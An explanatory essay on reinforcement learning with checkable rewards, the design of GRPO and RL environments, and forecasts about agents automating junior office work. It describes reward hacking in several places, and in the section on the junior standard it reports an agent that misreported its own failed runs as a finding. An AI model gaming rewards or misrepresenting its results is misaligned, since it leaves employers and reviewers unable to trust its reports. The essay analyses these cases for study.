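# Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the automation of entry-level office work

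## What is being claimed, and how the training works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have used it heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it especially on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass its tests. The same companies now sell these models as agents that work through tasks by themselves, opening files, running searches and filling in forms. Office work is an obvious market for agents, and the most routine office work usually goes to the newest employees.

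The claim is that more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers will make language models as dependable as a junior employee at carrying out instructions, and that employers will then hand entry-level office work to them. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, gave an early version of this claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas said the method can deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop", but thought this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics at that point.

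The whole claim holds only if four things are true, and each needs different evidence. First, training must be able to produce the skill. Experiments can test this by training a model and then giving it unfamiliar instructions. Second, the model must be dependable, which can be judged from repeated runs of the same task, comparisons with paid professionals, and records from firms that use agents. Third, it must be cheaper than a person. Cost estimates can test this if they include the cost of checking and repairing its work. Fourth, employers must hire fewer juniors because of it. Only employment data can show a fall in hiring, and establishing the cause takes further work, since firms cut junior hiring for many reasons.

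Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with human labour for just 0.3% of job tasks. The gap may be far smaller for office agents, since software needs no arms or motors, but it still has to be measured separately.

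### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A finance department might ask a new hire to reconcile March's 200 supplier invoices and report the discrepancies in a spreadsheet. Reconciling means comparing each invoice with the purchase order, which records what the firm agreed to buy and at what price, and often with the record of what arrived. The new hire must leave out discrepancies below £50, give an amount and a reason in every row, and not contact suppliers.

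The relevant training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on openly published models and training recipes, introduced the name. RLVR starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model can already do some of the reconciliation some of the time. RLVR requires this, because a model that never earns a reward learns nothing from the training.

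Developers then place the model in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tools and a way of grading the result. For the invoices, this would be a mock accounting system holding March's documents. The builder plants, say, 12 discrepancies in them and keeps a list. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that office tasks (expense reports, spreadsheets, customer records) had become a major growth area after mathematics and coding. Interviewees mostly put the price of building one task at $200 to $2,000.

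The model attempts the assignment many times, perhaps 16. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so it might open the purchase orders first in one attempt and go straight to the totals in another. A verifier, the program or model that checks an attempt, compares each finished report with the builder's list and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make what it did in the passing attempts more probable and what it did in the failing ones less probable. Then the cycle repeats. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers goes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert writes that behaviour that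 worked only occasionally in the original model becomes robust, which is close to a small-scale version of the claim.

The reward gives little information. An attempt that handles 199 invoices correctly and gets one wrong receives the same 0 as an attempt that never opens a file, and nothing in the training loop explains the error. Developers can make the reward more informative. Lambert describes partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed, and some methods also reward intermediate steps. But partial credit has to be designed carefully, because an agent rewarded only for the share of planted discrepancies it found could earn the full reward by flagging every invoice. That would be reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important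 quality of an environment.

In training on human preferences, the older approach, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This suits requests with no single right answer, such as Lambert's example of a request to explain opportunity cost. It also passes the judges' weaknesses on to the model. Douglas told Patel that people are rather bad at telling which answer is better and have a bias towards length. People could well prefer a long, confident invoice report that missed four discrepancies to a curt one that found all 12. A verifier with a list of the discrepancies would fail the long report every time, but it would not check whether anybody could read the curt one. Developers use both methods on the same model.

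A "verifiable" task can have more than one correct answer. According to Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, the method was almost called "RL with ground truth rewards". That name would have been too narrow, because many different programs can pass the same unit tests, and many differently worded reports can contain the same 12 discrepancies.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The update needs to know how much credit each attempt deserves. A 1 on a task that the model always passes is no news, while a 1 on a task that it nearly always fails is worth a lot. One common way of working this out is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced with a learned reward model and which others soon combined with verifiers. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) still took it as the baseline to improve on for instruction-following training. The method it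 simplified trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO does without that model and compares the attempts in a group with one another. Each attempt gets a score, its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at the invoices pass. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each pass therefore scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The four passes and twelve failures balance out to zero. (This divides by the group size when computing the variance, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Hugging Face, in its online course, uses the sample standard deviation, which would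 give +1.68 and −0.56 here. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

In the basic version, every token of a passing attempt receives the same +1.73, whether it belongs to a useful step or a wasted one. Over many groups, steps that appear mostly in passing attempts become more likely. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to shift a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, and a penalty discourages large drift from a reference copy of the model.

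| Passes out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of a pass | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, as in the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean (0 or 1). Every advantage is then zero (implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of all-pass tasks keeps rising during training, which leaves less to learn from in each batch. It therefore discards all-pass and all-fail groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results.

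That remedy takes many attempts when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a task. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, for a task the model passes with probability p, it takes on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to see at least one pass and one failure. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, a little over 4 at p = 0.25, and 100 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.99, a group of 16 attempts would all pass about 85% of the time. The errors that remain at a 99% pass rate are therefore the ones this procedure samples least often, yet they are what separates a good average from dependable work. The paper proposes an alternative that needs only one attempt per task, but it also gives low priority to tasks the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

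Environment builders work around the problem by adjusting difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. A 70% pass rate is too low for office work such as a monthly reconciliation, which would be wrong three months in ten. The hope is that practice on harder tasks will also raise the pass rate on easier ones towards 100%. It may, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

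### Following instructions, finishing a task, holding a job

People who argue about whether agents can "follow instructions" often mean quite different achievements, and the invoices help to separate them.

Instruction following means doing what a request asks, including its stated constraints and its evident purpose. Training experiments mostly measure something narrower. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, define "precise instruction following" as performing a task while obeying one or more constraints on the output that software can verify, such as a word limit or a required phrase. They wrote each constraint as a small checking function and trained with GRPO on 16 attempts per prompt, the group size used above. The constraints on the invoice report would fit this mould well. A short program can confirm that no row falls below £50 and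 that every row has an amount and a reason, and the activity log shows whether the agent emailed a supplier. Unfortunately, an empty spreadsheet passes all of these checks. (Training on constraints alone can in fact pull a model away from the underlying task, as Pyatkin and colleagues observed.)

The evident purpose is harder to define. Whoever asked for the reconciliation wants to avoid paying the wrong amount or the wrong people. If a supplier's bank details changed halfway through March, a sensible employee would mention it, even if all the amounts match and nobody asked. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tax assignments from a company that sells training data, includes a similar case. A client asked which of two dates would be better for selling a home. The agent correctly found that both dates met the residence rule for a tax exclusion of up to $250,000, but it didn't mention that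 the client would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale was delayed.

Task completion means delivering a finished piece of work that the person who asked for it would accept. A program can check much of this for invoices, more than for most office work. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark, defines errors that a program can recognise: a subtotal and tax that do not add up to the stated total, a payment whose split across invoices cannot be reconciled, and a foreign-currency settlement that does not match the cash paid. Matching invoices against purchase orders is less clear-cut. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists what a reconciliation agent has to take into account, including tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and rules specific to one customer. A program can apply such rules once somebody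 has written them down, but often nobody has.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) shows which parts of one office task a program can check. A language model has to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags those a person should examine. The model isn't given the decision rule and has to learn it by questioning the stakeholder. The agent is then scored on 60 test invoices. Program checks determine 80% of the score, based on whether each decision to flag was right, what share of the faulty invoices the agent caught, and whether it named the right type of fault. For the other 20%, another language model judges whether the agent's stated reason names the correct discrepancy in enough detail for an accounts clerk to act on. Such a judge can also serve as a verifier in training, but it makes mistakes.

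Even the 80% depends on an answer key. Someone decided in advance which invoices were faulty, just as the builder of the training environment planted 12 discrepancies and kept a list of them. A company checking its real March invoices has no such list. A program can still confirm that the totals add up, but it cannot check whether the agent found every discrepancy, or whether a strange charge reflects a price rise that two managers agreed over the phone. Work that is verifiable in training may therefore need a human reviewer in use.

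Acceptance is also closer to all-or-nothing than a percentage score suggests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's own regular work and marked it against the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models met 65% of the items on the marking scheme, but the researchers called this a failed task because they would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. Similarly, a reconciliation that finds 8 of the 12 discrepancies is useful as a draft, but somebody still has to go through all 200 invoices to find the other four.

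An assignment that starts with a folder of documents and ends with a spreadsheet leaves out much of what a job involves. The analyst who reconciles the March accounts also reconciles April's, remembers that one supplier always bills freight separately, finds out why the warehouse records arrive late, notices when the procedure has stopped making sense, and picks up other work in between. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the same point about three well-known tests of paid digital work in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. The tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so progress on them should correlate with real usefulness, but a high score would not mean that software can do a whole profession. Employers can still hire fewer people without automating a whole job, because if agents take over half of what five juniors do, three juniors may be enough.

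### The junior standard

"As dependable as a junior employee" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Here, a junior employee means a new employee who completes routine assignments under light supervision, reports obstacles and improves with feedback.

Light supervision takes different forms in different occupations. A new analyst prepares reconciliations and updates figures, and a senior colleague checks them before they reach a client or the accounts. A paralegal assembles files and drafts routine documents for a lawyer, who signs them and takes responsibility for them. Support agents resolve common complaints, perhaps with authority to refund small sums, and pass on the rest, while a supervisor reads a sample of the conversations. A junior programmer fixes small, well-described faults, and another programmer reads each change before it goes into the product. In most of these jobs,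 review is heavy in the first weeks and later covers only samples and unusual cases. Supervision counts as light only if checking the work takes much less time than doing it, since a manager who has to redo a reconciliation to trust it gains nothing by delegating it.

Employers put up with newcomers' many mistakes for reasons that do not all apply to software. The firm is paying partly for the employee the junior will become. Juniors also tend to remember corrections, so an analyst told once about the separate freight bills does not flag them again in April. Agents are worse at retaining what they learn on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence, in one test, that models learned from playing a complex board game repeatedly. Firms can store corrections as written notes and feed them back to the agent, though Douglas considered it an open question whether that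 would be enough. However, a correction that a developer manages to train into a model reaches every copy at once.

The other reason is that a junior's mistakes usually come with some warning. New employees ask questions, hesitate, and admit that they could not find the February file, so the reviewer knows where to look. Hong and colleagues describe an agent that gave no such warning. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A junior might also set the limit too low, but presenting the result as a discovery is worse because a busy reviewer could easily believe it.

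For this reason, no single error rate defines the standard. An agent that misses one discrepancy in twelve but flags the invoices it is unsure about may be easier to use than one that misses one in fifty and reports all 200 invoices with the same confidence. When the second agent misses a discrepancy, the firm pays the wrong amount and may not find out until the supplier complains or an auditor finds the error.

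## The argument that more training will close the gap, and the replies

Douglas argued for this in the same conversation in which he told Patel that reinforcement learning had finally worked. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic colleague who studies what happens inside language models, took part too. Put in order, their argument runs:

1. Given a clean feedback loop, meaning a reward that nearly always tells good work from bad, reinforcement learning can make a language model as reliable as a human expert.
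2. Developers can build such loops for office tasks, or collect enough data on how people do them.
3. Office salaries add up to so much money that this would pay, even if developers had to teach every task separately.
4. Present methods are therefore enough to automate office work, and this should happen within about five years.

Douglas and Bricken both thought the conclusion would hold even if algorithms stopped improving, though Douglas did not expect them to stop. It therefore depends on engineering effort and money rather than a new discovery, and most of the replies dispute how much these can achieve.

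The first premise had the best support, at least in competitive programming and mathematics. Patel brought up a study suggesting that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach with enough tries. Bricken replied that a real task allows a huge number of possible actions, and that reliability requires narrowing them to the reasonable ones. That may be enough for routine office work, where an employer would be happy with a model that always did what it now does sometimes, whether or not the training had added any new ability.

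Douglas thought a "drop-in white collar worker", software that a firm could put into an office job much as it would a new hire, was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, omitted the hyphen and reported a "drop in white-collar workers", which turned a forecast about what software could do into one about employment. Douglas also expected that, between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, "or a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". These are rather different achievements, and either would satisfy the forecast, so it is easier to meet than it first sounds.

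According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that same month that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His forecast depends on employers acting on what the software can do, a step that Douglas and Bricken's argument leaves out. Axios suggested that firms might first stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace the people they have. Because the forecast says only that this "could" happen and its window runs to May 2030, the absence of large job losses in 2026 cannot refute it.

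### Which office tasks can have a feedback loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described more exactly which tasks suit this training in *Verifiability* (2025). He argued that traditional software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. The task's environment should be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

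The mock accounting system with its 12 planted discrepancies meets all three conditions, but a firm's real accounts meet none of them. Nobody can unsend an email to a supplier, the March invoices arrive only once a year, and there is no list of correct answers. Developers therefore train agents in a simulated office, and how useful this training is depends on how much of a real office the simulation includes.

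Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks may still carry over to office work. In a review of the year 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy observed that models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles had learned on their own to break a problem into intermediate steps and go back and forth over it. Reconciling invoices requires the same habits.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, compares current reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers used to adapt each model to one narrow job. GPT-3, after training on an enormous range of text, could attempt many jobs from a few examples. Mechanize argues that training across thousands of varied environments would give agents the same ability.

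Building thousands of environments by hand is slow, so Mechanize proposes "replication training". The developer picks an existing program and gives the model a detailed specification of it. The model writes its own version, and the verifier runs both versions on the same inputs and rewards the model if the outputs match. Developers could begin with small command-line tools and go on to websites and large applications. So much software exists that they would not soon run out of programs to copy.

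Copying programs is an odd way to prepare for office work, but Mechanize says it gives models practice in reading long instructions accurately, following them exactly, noticing their own mistakes and working for a long time. A manager would want all of these skills in a junior employee. The task gives no practice in handling an incomplete or ambiguous brief, because the specification is detailed and the model can resolve any doubt by checking the reference program. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

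Office archives can partly serve as an answer key. A developer could have an agent redo last year's reconciliations and reward it for matching what the firm filed. But the filed versions contain whatever mistakes nobody caught, and the agent would learn to repeat them.

Much office work also involves using programs built for people, with menus and forms. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between this and programming, though he thought the training loops were somewhat harder to set up. Agents were worse at it in 2025 partly because the labs had focused on other things. Coding was worth more, and researchers liked to work on problems they found impressive, such as competition mathematics. Hardly any of them felt that way about an Excel model. If this neglect caused the gap, the gap should close once labs give office work more attention.

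In a June essay, Patel (2025) expected progress to be slower. The internet supplied the text for language models, but there is no comparable store of data on people using computers. Patel quoted Mechanize's own remark that all the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4. Patel also noted that about two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea of training on checkable mathematics and code looks simple in hindsight.

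Progress since then favours Douglas's view. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. But Amodei also said that unreliable computer use was one of the things still holding up deployment.

Getting better at using software won't give an agent missing information, though. Douglas had once thought that agents lacked "extra nines of reliability", as in the step from 99% success to 99.9%, but by May 2025 thought they were struggling more with missing context and loosely defined tasks. Bricken still attributed their problems to reliability. The difference matters for juniors' work because practice can reduce an agent's slips in matching invoices to orders, but the agent still won't know that two managers agreed a price rise over the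 phone. It can ask about such things, and when Patel wanted to know whether agents would point out the items they were unsure of, Douglas said they would by the end of 2026, but expected that doing it consistently would be "somewhat tricky".

### When the result comes late or depends on taste

Some office work can't be checked until long after it is done. It takes a year to see whether a shortlist of job applicants was a good one, and an aggressive tax deduction may be tested only if the tax authorities examine it. Other work, such as a briefing note, has no correct answer that everyone would accept.

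Douglas replied to the problem of delay by arguing that longer tasks can be easier to judge. It is easier to see whether a finished website works, stays up and is liked by people than to say whether one line of its code is good. Douglas's most extreme example was making money on the internet, which takes a hierarchy of skills but has a result that anyone can check on a bank statement. A model can learn from such a task only if it succeeds occasionally, so it has to learn the simpler parts first.

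Patel objected that this uses a lot of agent time for each lesson. If a task takes an agent two hours, a group of 16 attempts uses 32 agent-hours and yields 16 pass-or-fail scores. Bricken answered that people practise the hard parts of a task separately and that good models could do the same. Douglas added that developers can run many attempts at once, but conceded that in biology they would still have to wait for the cells to grow. Office work also involves waiting for client replies, month-ends and audits. A simulated client can reply immediately, but the agent then learns to satisfy the simulation rather than a real client.

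Rewarding a clear outcome can also encourage the wrong conduct. Suppose a firm rewarded its reconciliation agent whenever no supplier complained for six months. The agent could earn that reward by approving every overcharge, because suppliers seldom complain about being overpaid. Douglas saw the same danger in the goal of making money, which he said had "incredible scope for misalignment", meaning that a model might pursue it in ways nobody intended. Although judging by outcome makes the score easier to compute, the employer then has the harder task of choosing an outcome that covers everything it cares about.

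Taste is harder to train. Douglas expected AI to do Nobel-worthy science before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because scientific work can be checked at more points. In February 2026 Amodei was likewise slightly less confident about writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars than about coding, but he said that skills learned on verifiable tasks were already generalising substantially to other tasks. That claim needs measurements to support it, and he gave none in the exchange.

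Most entry-level work is routine, which makes it easier to train models to do. The difficulty of rewarding good taste is therefore a bigger obstacle to automating a senior accountant's work than a trainee's reconciliations.

### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is that people earn their pay by getting better at a particular job. Patel spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for the podcast, and rated the results five out of ten. The bigger problem was that the model did not improve, however much Patel rewrote its instructions, whereas a human editor who started at five would get better over the following months.

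The essay compares this to teaching the saxophone by having a student make one attempt and leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel had also seen notes fail in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses a long session into a summary so that it can continue. It would often undo an improvement that had taken real effort because the summary left out the reason for it.

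On these grounds Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, AI would eventually eliminate less than 25% of white-collar jobs. Although this is a sceptic's estimate, juniors could still suffer a great deal of harm, because the figure covers white-collar workers of every age and the losses may not be spread evenly.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagreed in a reply under Patel's essay. Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like a reinforcement learning update. The feedback may come from a colleague or from looking at one's own result, and a model could learn from both. Greenblatt thought that models were worse at this as a matter of degree, because they learn less from each experience and are poor at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable once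 they optimise for that judgement. Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of learning on the job was what held agents back on most useful tasks, since in software they more often failed through confusion or incompetence.

Neither of them dwelt on a practical obstacle that Douglas had described in May. A junior can ask what a manager's feedback meant, but ordinary office feedback is hard to turn into a reward for a model. When Claude's suggested code was 90% right, Douglas would sometimes close it and paste in the part that was wanted. A system that treated the closed window as a rejection would learn the wrong lesson. A thumbs-up can also mislead, since it may reward a model for flattering the user.

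One author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, also replied to Patel, mainly about dates. The author gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would speed up AI research and bring the solution sooner. Patel's date for this was 2032. In the scenario, a clumsy version arrives first, with developers retraining the model every week, and later every day, on data that includes what it did at work.

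By February 2026 Amodei was arguing that agents might not need the ability at all. Anthropic's engineers seldom complained that Claude was new to the company, because it could read the whole codebase before starting. What takes a new programmer six months, the model did within its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Amodei thought that a window of a million tokens could hold days of human learning, and that this together with broad training might be enough for most purposes. (He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.)

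Patel replied that programming is a special case, because a codebase records nearly everything a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs leave such a record. This seems right about Patel's video editors, who learn what an audience enjoys, but less clearly right about routine accounts work. A rule that one supplier bills freight separately fits on one line, and an agent can read a thousand such lines every morning. The agent would have more trouble with rules that nobody thought to write down, and with written rules that conflict. Neither side offered figures on how much of a junior's improvement comes from learning simple written rules and how much from learning to handle these harder cases.

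### What the trade in RL environments implies

The premise about money looks strong at first. At $2,000 each, the top of the usual range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, a million training tasks would cost $2 billion, plus computing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel puts the pay of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year.

But the calculation only works for skills that many firms share. If a firm has its own reconciliation rules, 200 practice tasks at $1,000 each would cost it $200,000, several years of a junior's pay. Patel gives the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at a dinner with the biologist said that this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently,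 and that the biologist would have another small task the next day. A separate training project for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a person learns them on the job.

The calculation would change if models could build their own practice tasks from a manager's comments. Patel considered this in June and thought it sounded really hard.

The December essay goes further and treats the trade in environments as evidence. Companies were paying to teach models to use a web browser and build financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this effort would be wasted if models were soon going to learn on the job, and that if they were not, human-level AI is not close. People do not need to practise using every program they might one day need. So the labs' spending suggests that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

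Patel considers two answers to this. The first is that the labs need the training only to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades, and notes that such a researcher would hardly need training in making slides. The second is that teaching common skills once is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to the company.

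When Patel put the puzzle to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was not trying to cover every skill. The first GPT model learned from a narrow range of text, largely fiction, and generalized poorly to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize more widely too, as training spreads from competition mathematics to code and then many other tasks. On this view, a lab buys an Excel environment for the same reason it once collected web pages, to broaden training so that the model picks up skills it was not taught.

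Buying environments is consistent with both accounts, so the purchases don't show which is right. It would help to train models on different numbers of environments and compare how well they do on tasks unlike any they practised. If performance on unfamiliar tasks keeps rising as environments are added, Amodei's comparison holds. If each new environment improves only its own task, Patel is right that somebody will have to build the skills in one by one.

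Even then, Patel's argument would count more against human-level AI than against the automation of junior work. Patel may well be right that no fixed set of skills can automate even a single job. But expense reports, data entry and invoice matching are similar enough across firms that developers could train models to do each one at a profit, and firms could then manage with fewer juniors.

Some people who accept that RL environments have been poor expect good ones to bring a sudden leap in capabilities. Greenblatt argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay for Redwood. The companies have been improving their environments all along, so the trend in AI capabilities already includes those gains. Further improvement may sustain that trend without pushing progress above it. The argument still allows for fast progress, because the trend was already steep.

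### How the forecasts have changed

| Who and when | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, to Patel, May 2025 | Agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work | End of 2025 to May 2026 |
| Douglas, to Patel, May 2025 | Agents reliably handle receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 |
| Douglas, to Patel, May 2025 | A drop-in white-collar worker | Very likely by May 2027, almost certain by May 2030 |
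| Amodei, to Axios, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei, to Patel, February 2026 | AI matches a video editor with six months on the job | About even odds by 2027 to 2029 |

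The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Douglas would not promise Patel that an agent could be highly trusted to do a person's taxes by May 2026, and he said later success would depend on whether somebody at a lab cared enough to train for it. Patel, the sceptic, gave a 50% chance that an agent could do a harder version of the task by 2028.

Amodei's view of AI's effect on employment has changed more than once. In an essay of January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by May Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as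 productive. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy more than such adjustments can absorb. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June Amodei was warning again, this time that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

The next month, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, took a calmer view and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's reasons were that Claude's abilities are uneven, that it does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's classification, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

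That uneven progress can be worse for juniors than for the workforce as a whole. Amodei himself distinguishes several milestones in software that people tend to confuse: AI writing 90% of the code, AI doing 90% of engineers' tasks, and employers needing 90% fewer engineers. When AI does 90% of the tasks, plenty of work may remain, but it consists of directing agents and catching their mistakes, which firms usually assign to experienced engineers.

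## Training experiments on instruction following

Amodei expects models that practise many kinds of task to get better at kinds they have never practised, but Patel doubts it. Researchers have tested a modest version of this idea by training small models to follow one set of instructions and then giving them a different set. Most of these instructions concern the form of an answer, which a program can check easily.

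### Instructions that a program can check

The standard test, IFEval, uses 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum number of words. By mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) scored over 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had become good at those 25 kinds but not at obeying constraints in general. They wrote 58 new kinds, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on them.

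Their benchmark, IFBench, consists of 300 prompts that add the new constraints to requests real people had made to chatbots. One constraint is that the response must contain two statements for every question. The researchers kept the constraints and the requests out of the training data, so a model cannot do well by memorizing them.

Each constraint starts as a template with a blank, such as "use at most N sentences". For this template, the checking function counts the sentences in the reply and compares the total with N. To make a training example, the researchers fill in N and add the constraint to an ordinary request. They often add several constraints at once, using a list of conflicts to make sure that no two contradict each other. The reward is a weighted sum of the checks that the reply passes and doesn't depend on whether the reply answers the request.

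Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint and 29 others. One run began with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already learned from example answers and from preferences between answers. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which tests kinds of constraint that were not in the training. So the training carried over to new kinds of constraint, though the model still failed on them more than half the time.

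The gain was uneven. The score rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about individual words, but only from 45% to 53% on counting. The "unseen" constraints were also only partly new, because the researchers chose training constraints that exercise copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests those skills too.

Transfer was more limited in other runs. Some models were trained and tested on the same kinds of instruction but with different ranges of numbers, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in the test. They consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range removed the problem. An office equivalent would be an agent that follows a £50 threshold but becomes less dependable when the firm raises it to £5,000.

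Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones during training. With the same prompts and checks, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, they scored 30.6% and 29.3%. Nearly all of reinforcement learning's advantage in this comparison was therefore on the kinds of constraint used in training.

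### Instructions that need a judge

A program can't check most of what managers ask for, such as keeping an email friendly. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a second language model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else, including style and content. The reward is the average of two scores, each 0 or 1, one for meeting all the constraints that code can check and one for meeting all the others.

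The researchers built 22,000 training instructions, with about six constraints each, from existing requests and answers. A model listed constraints that each answer already met, and they added these to the original request. Few of the resulting instructions are impossible to follow, because the existing answer already meets the constraints.

Training raised the IFEval score of an earlier Tülu 3 model, which had been trained only on example answers, from 68.4% to 84.5%. The new training used only single requests in English, yet the model's score on the third turn of multilingual conversations also rose, from 40.3% to 54.0%. Its score on a test of standing instructions, which a firm gives an agent once and expects it to apply to every later request, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. This kind of transfer is more useful for office work than a better ratio of statements to questions.

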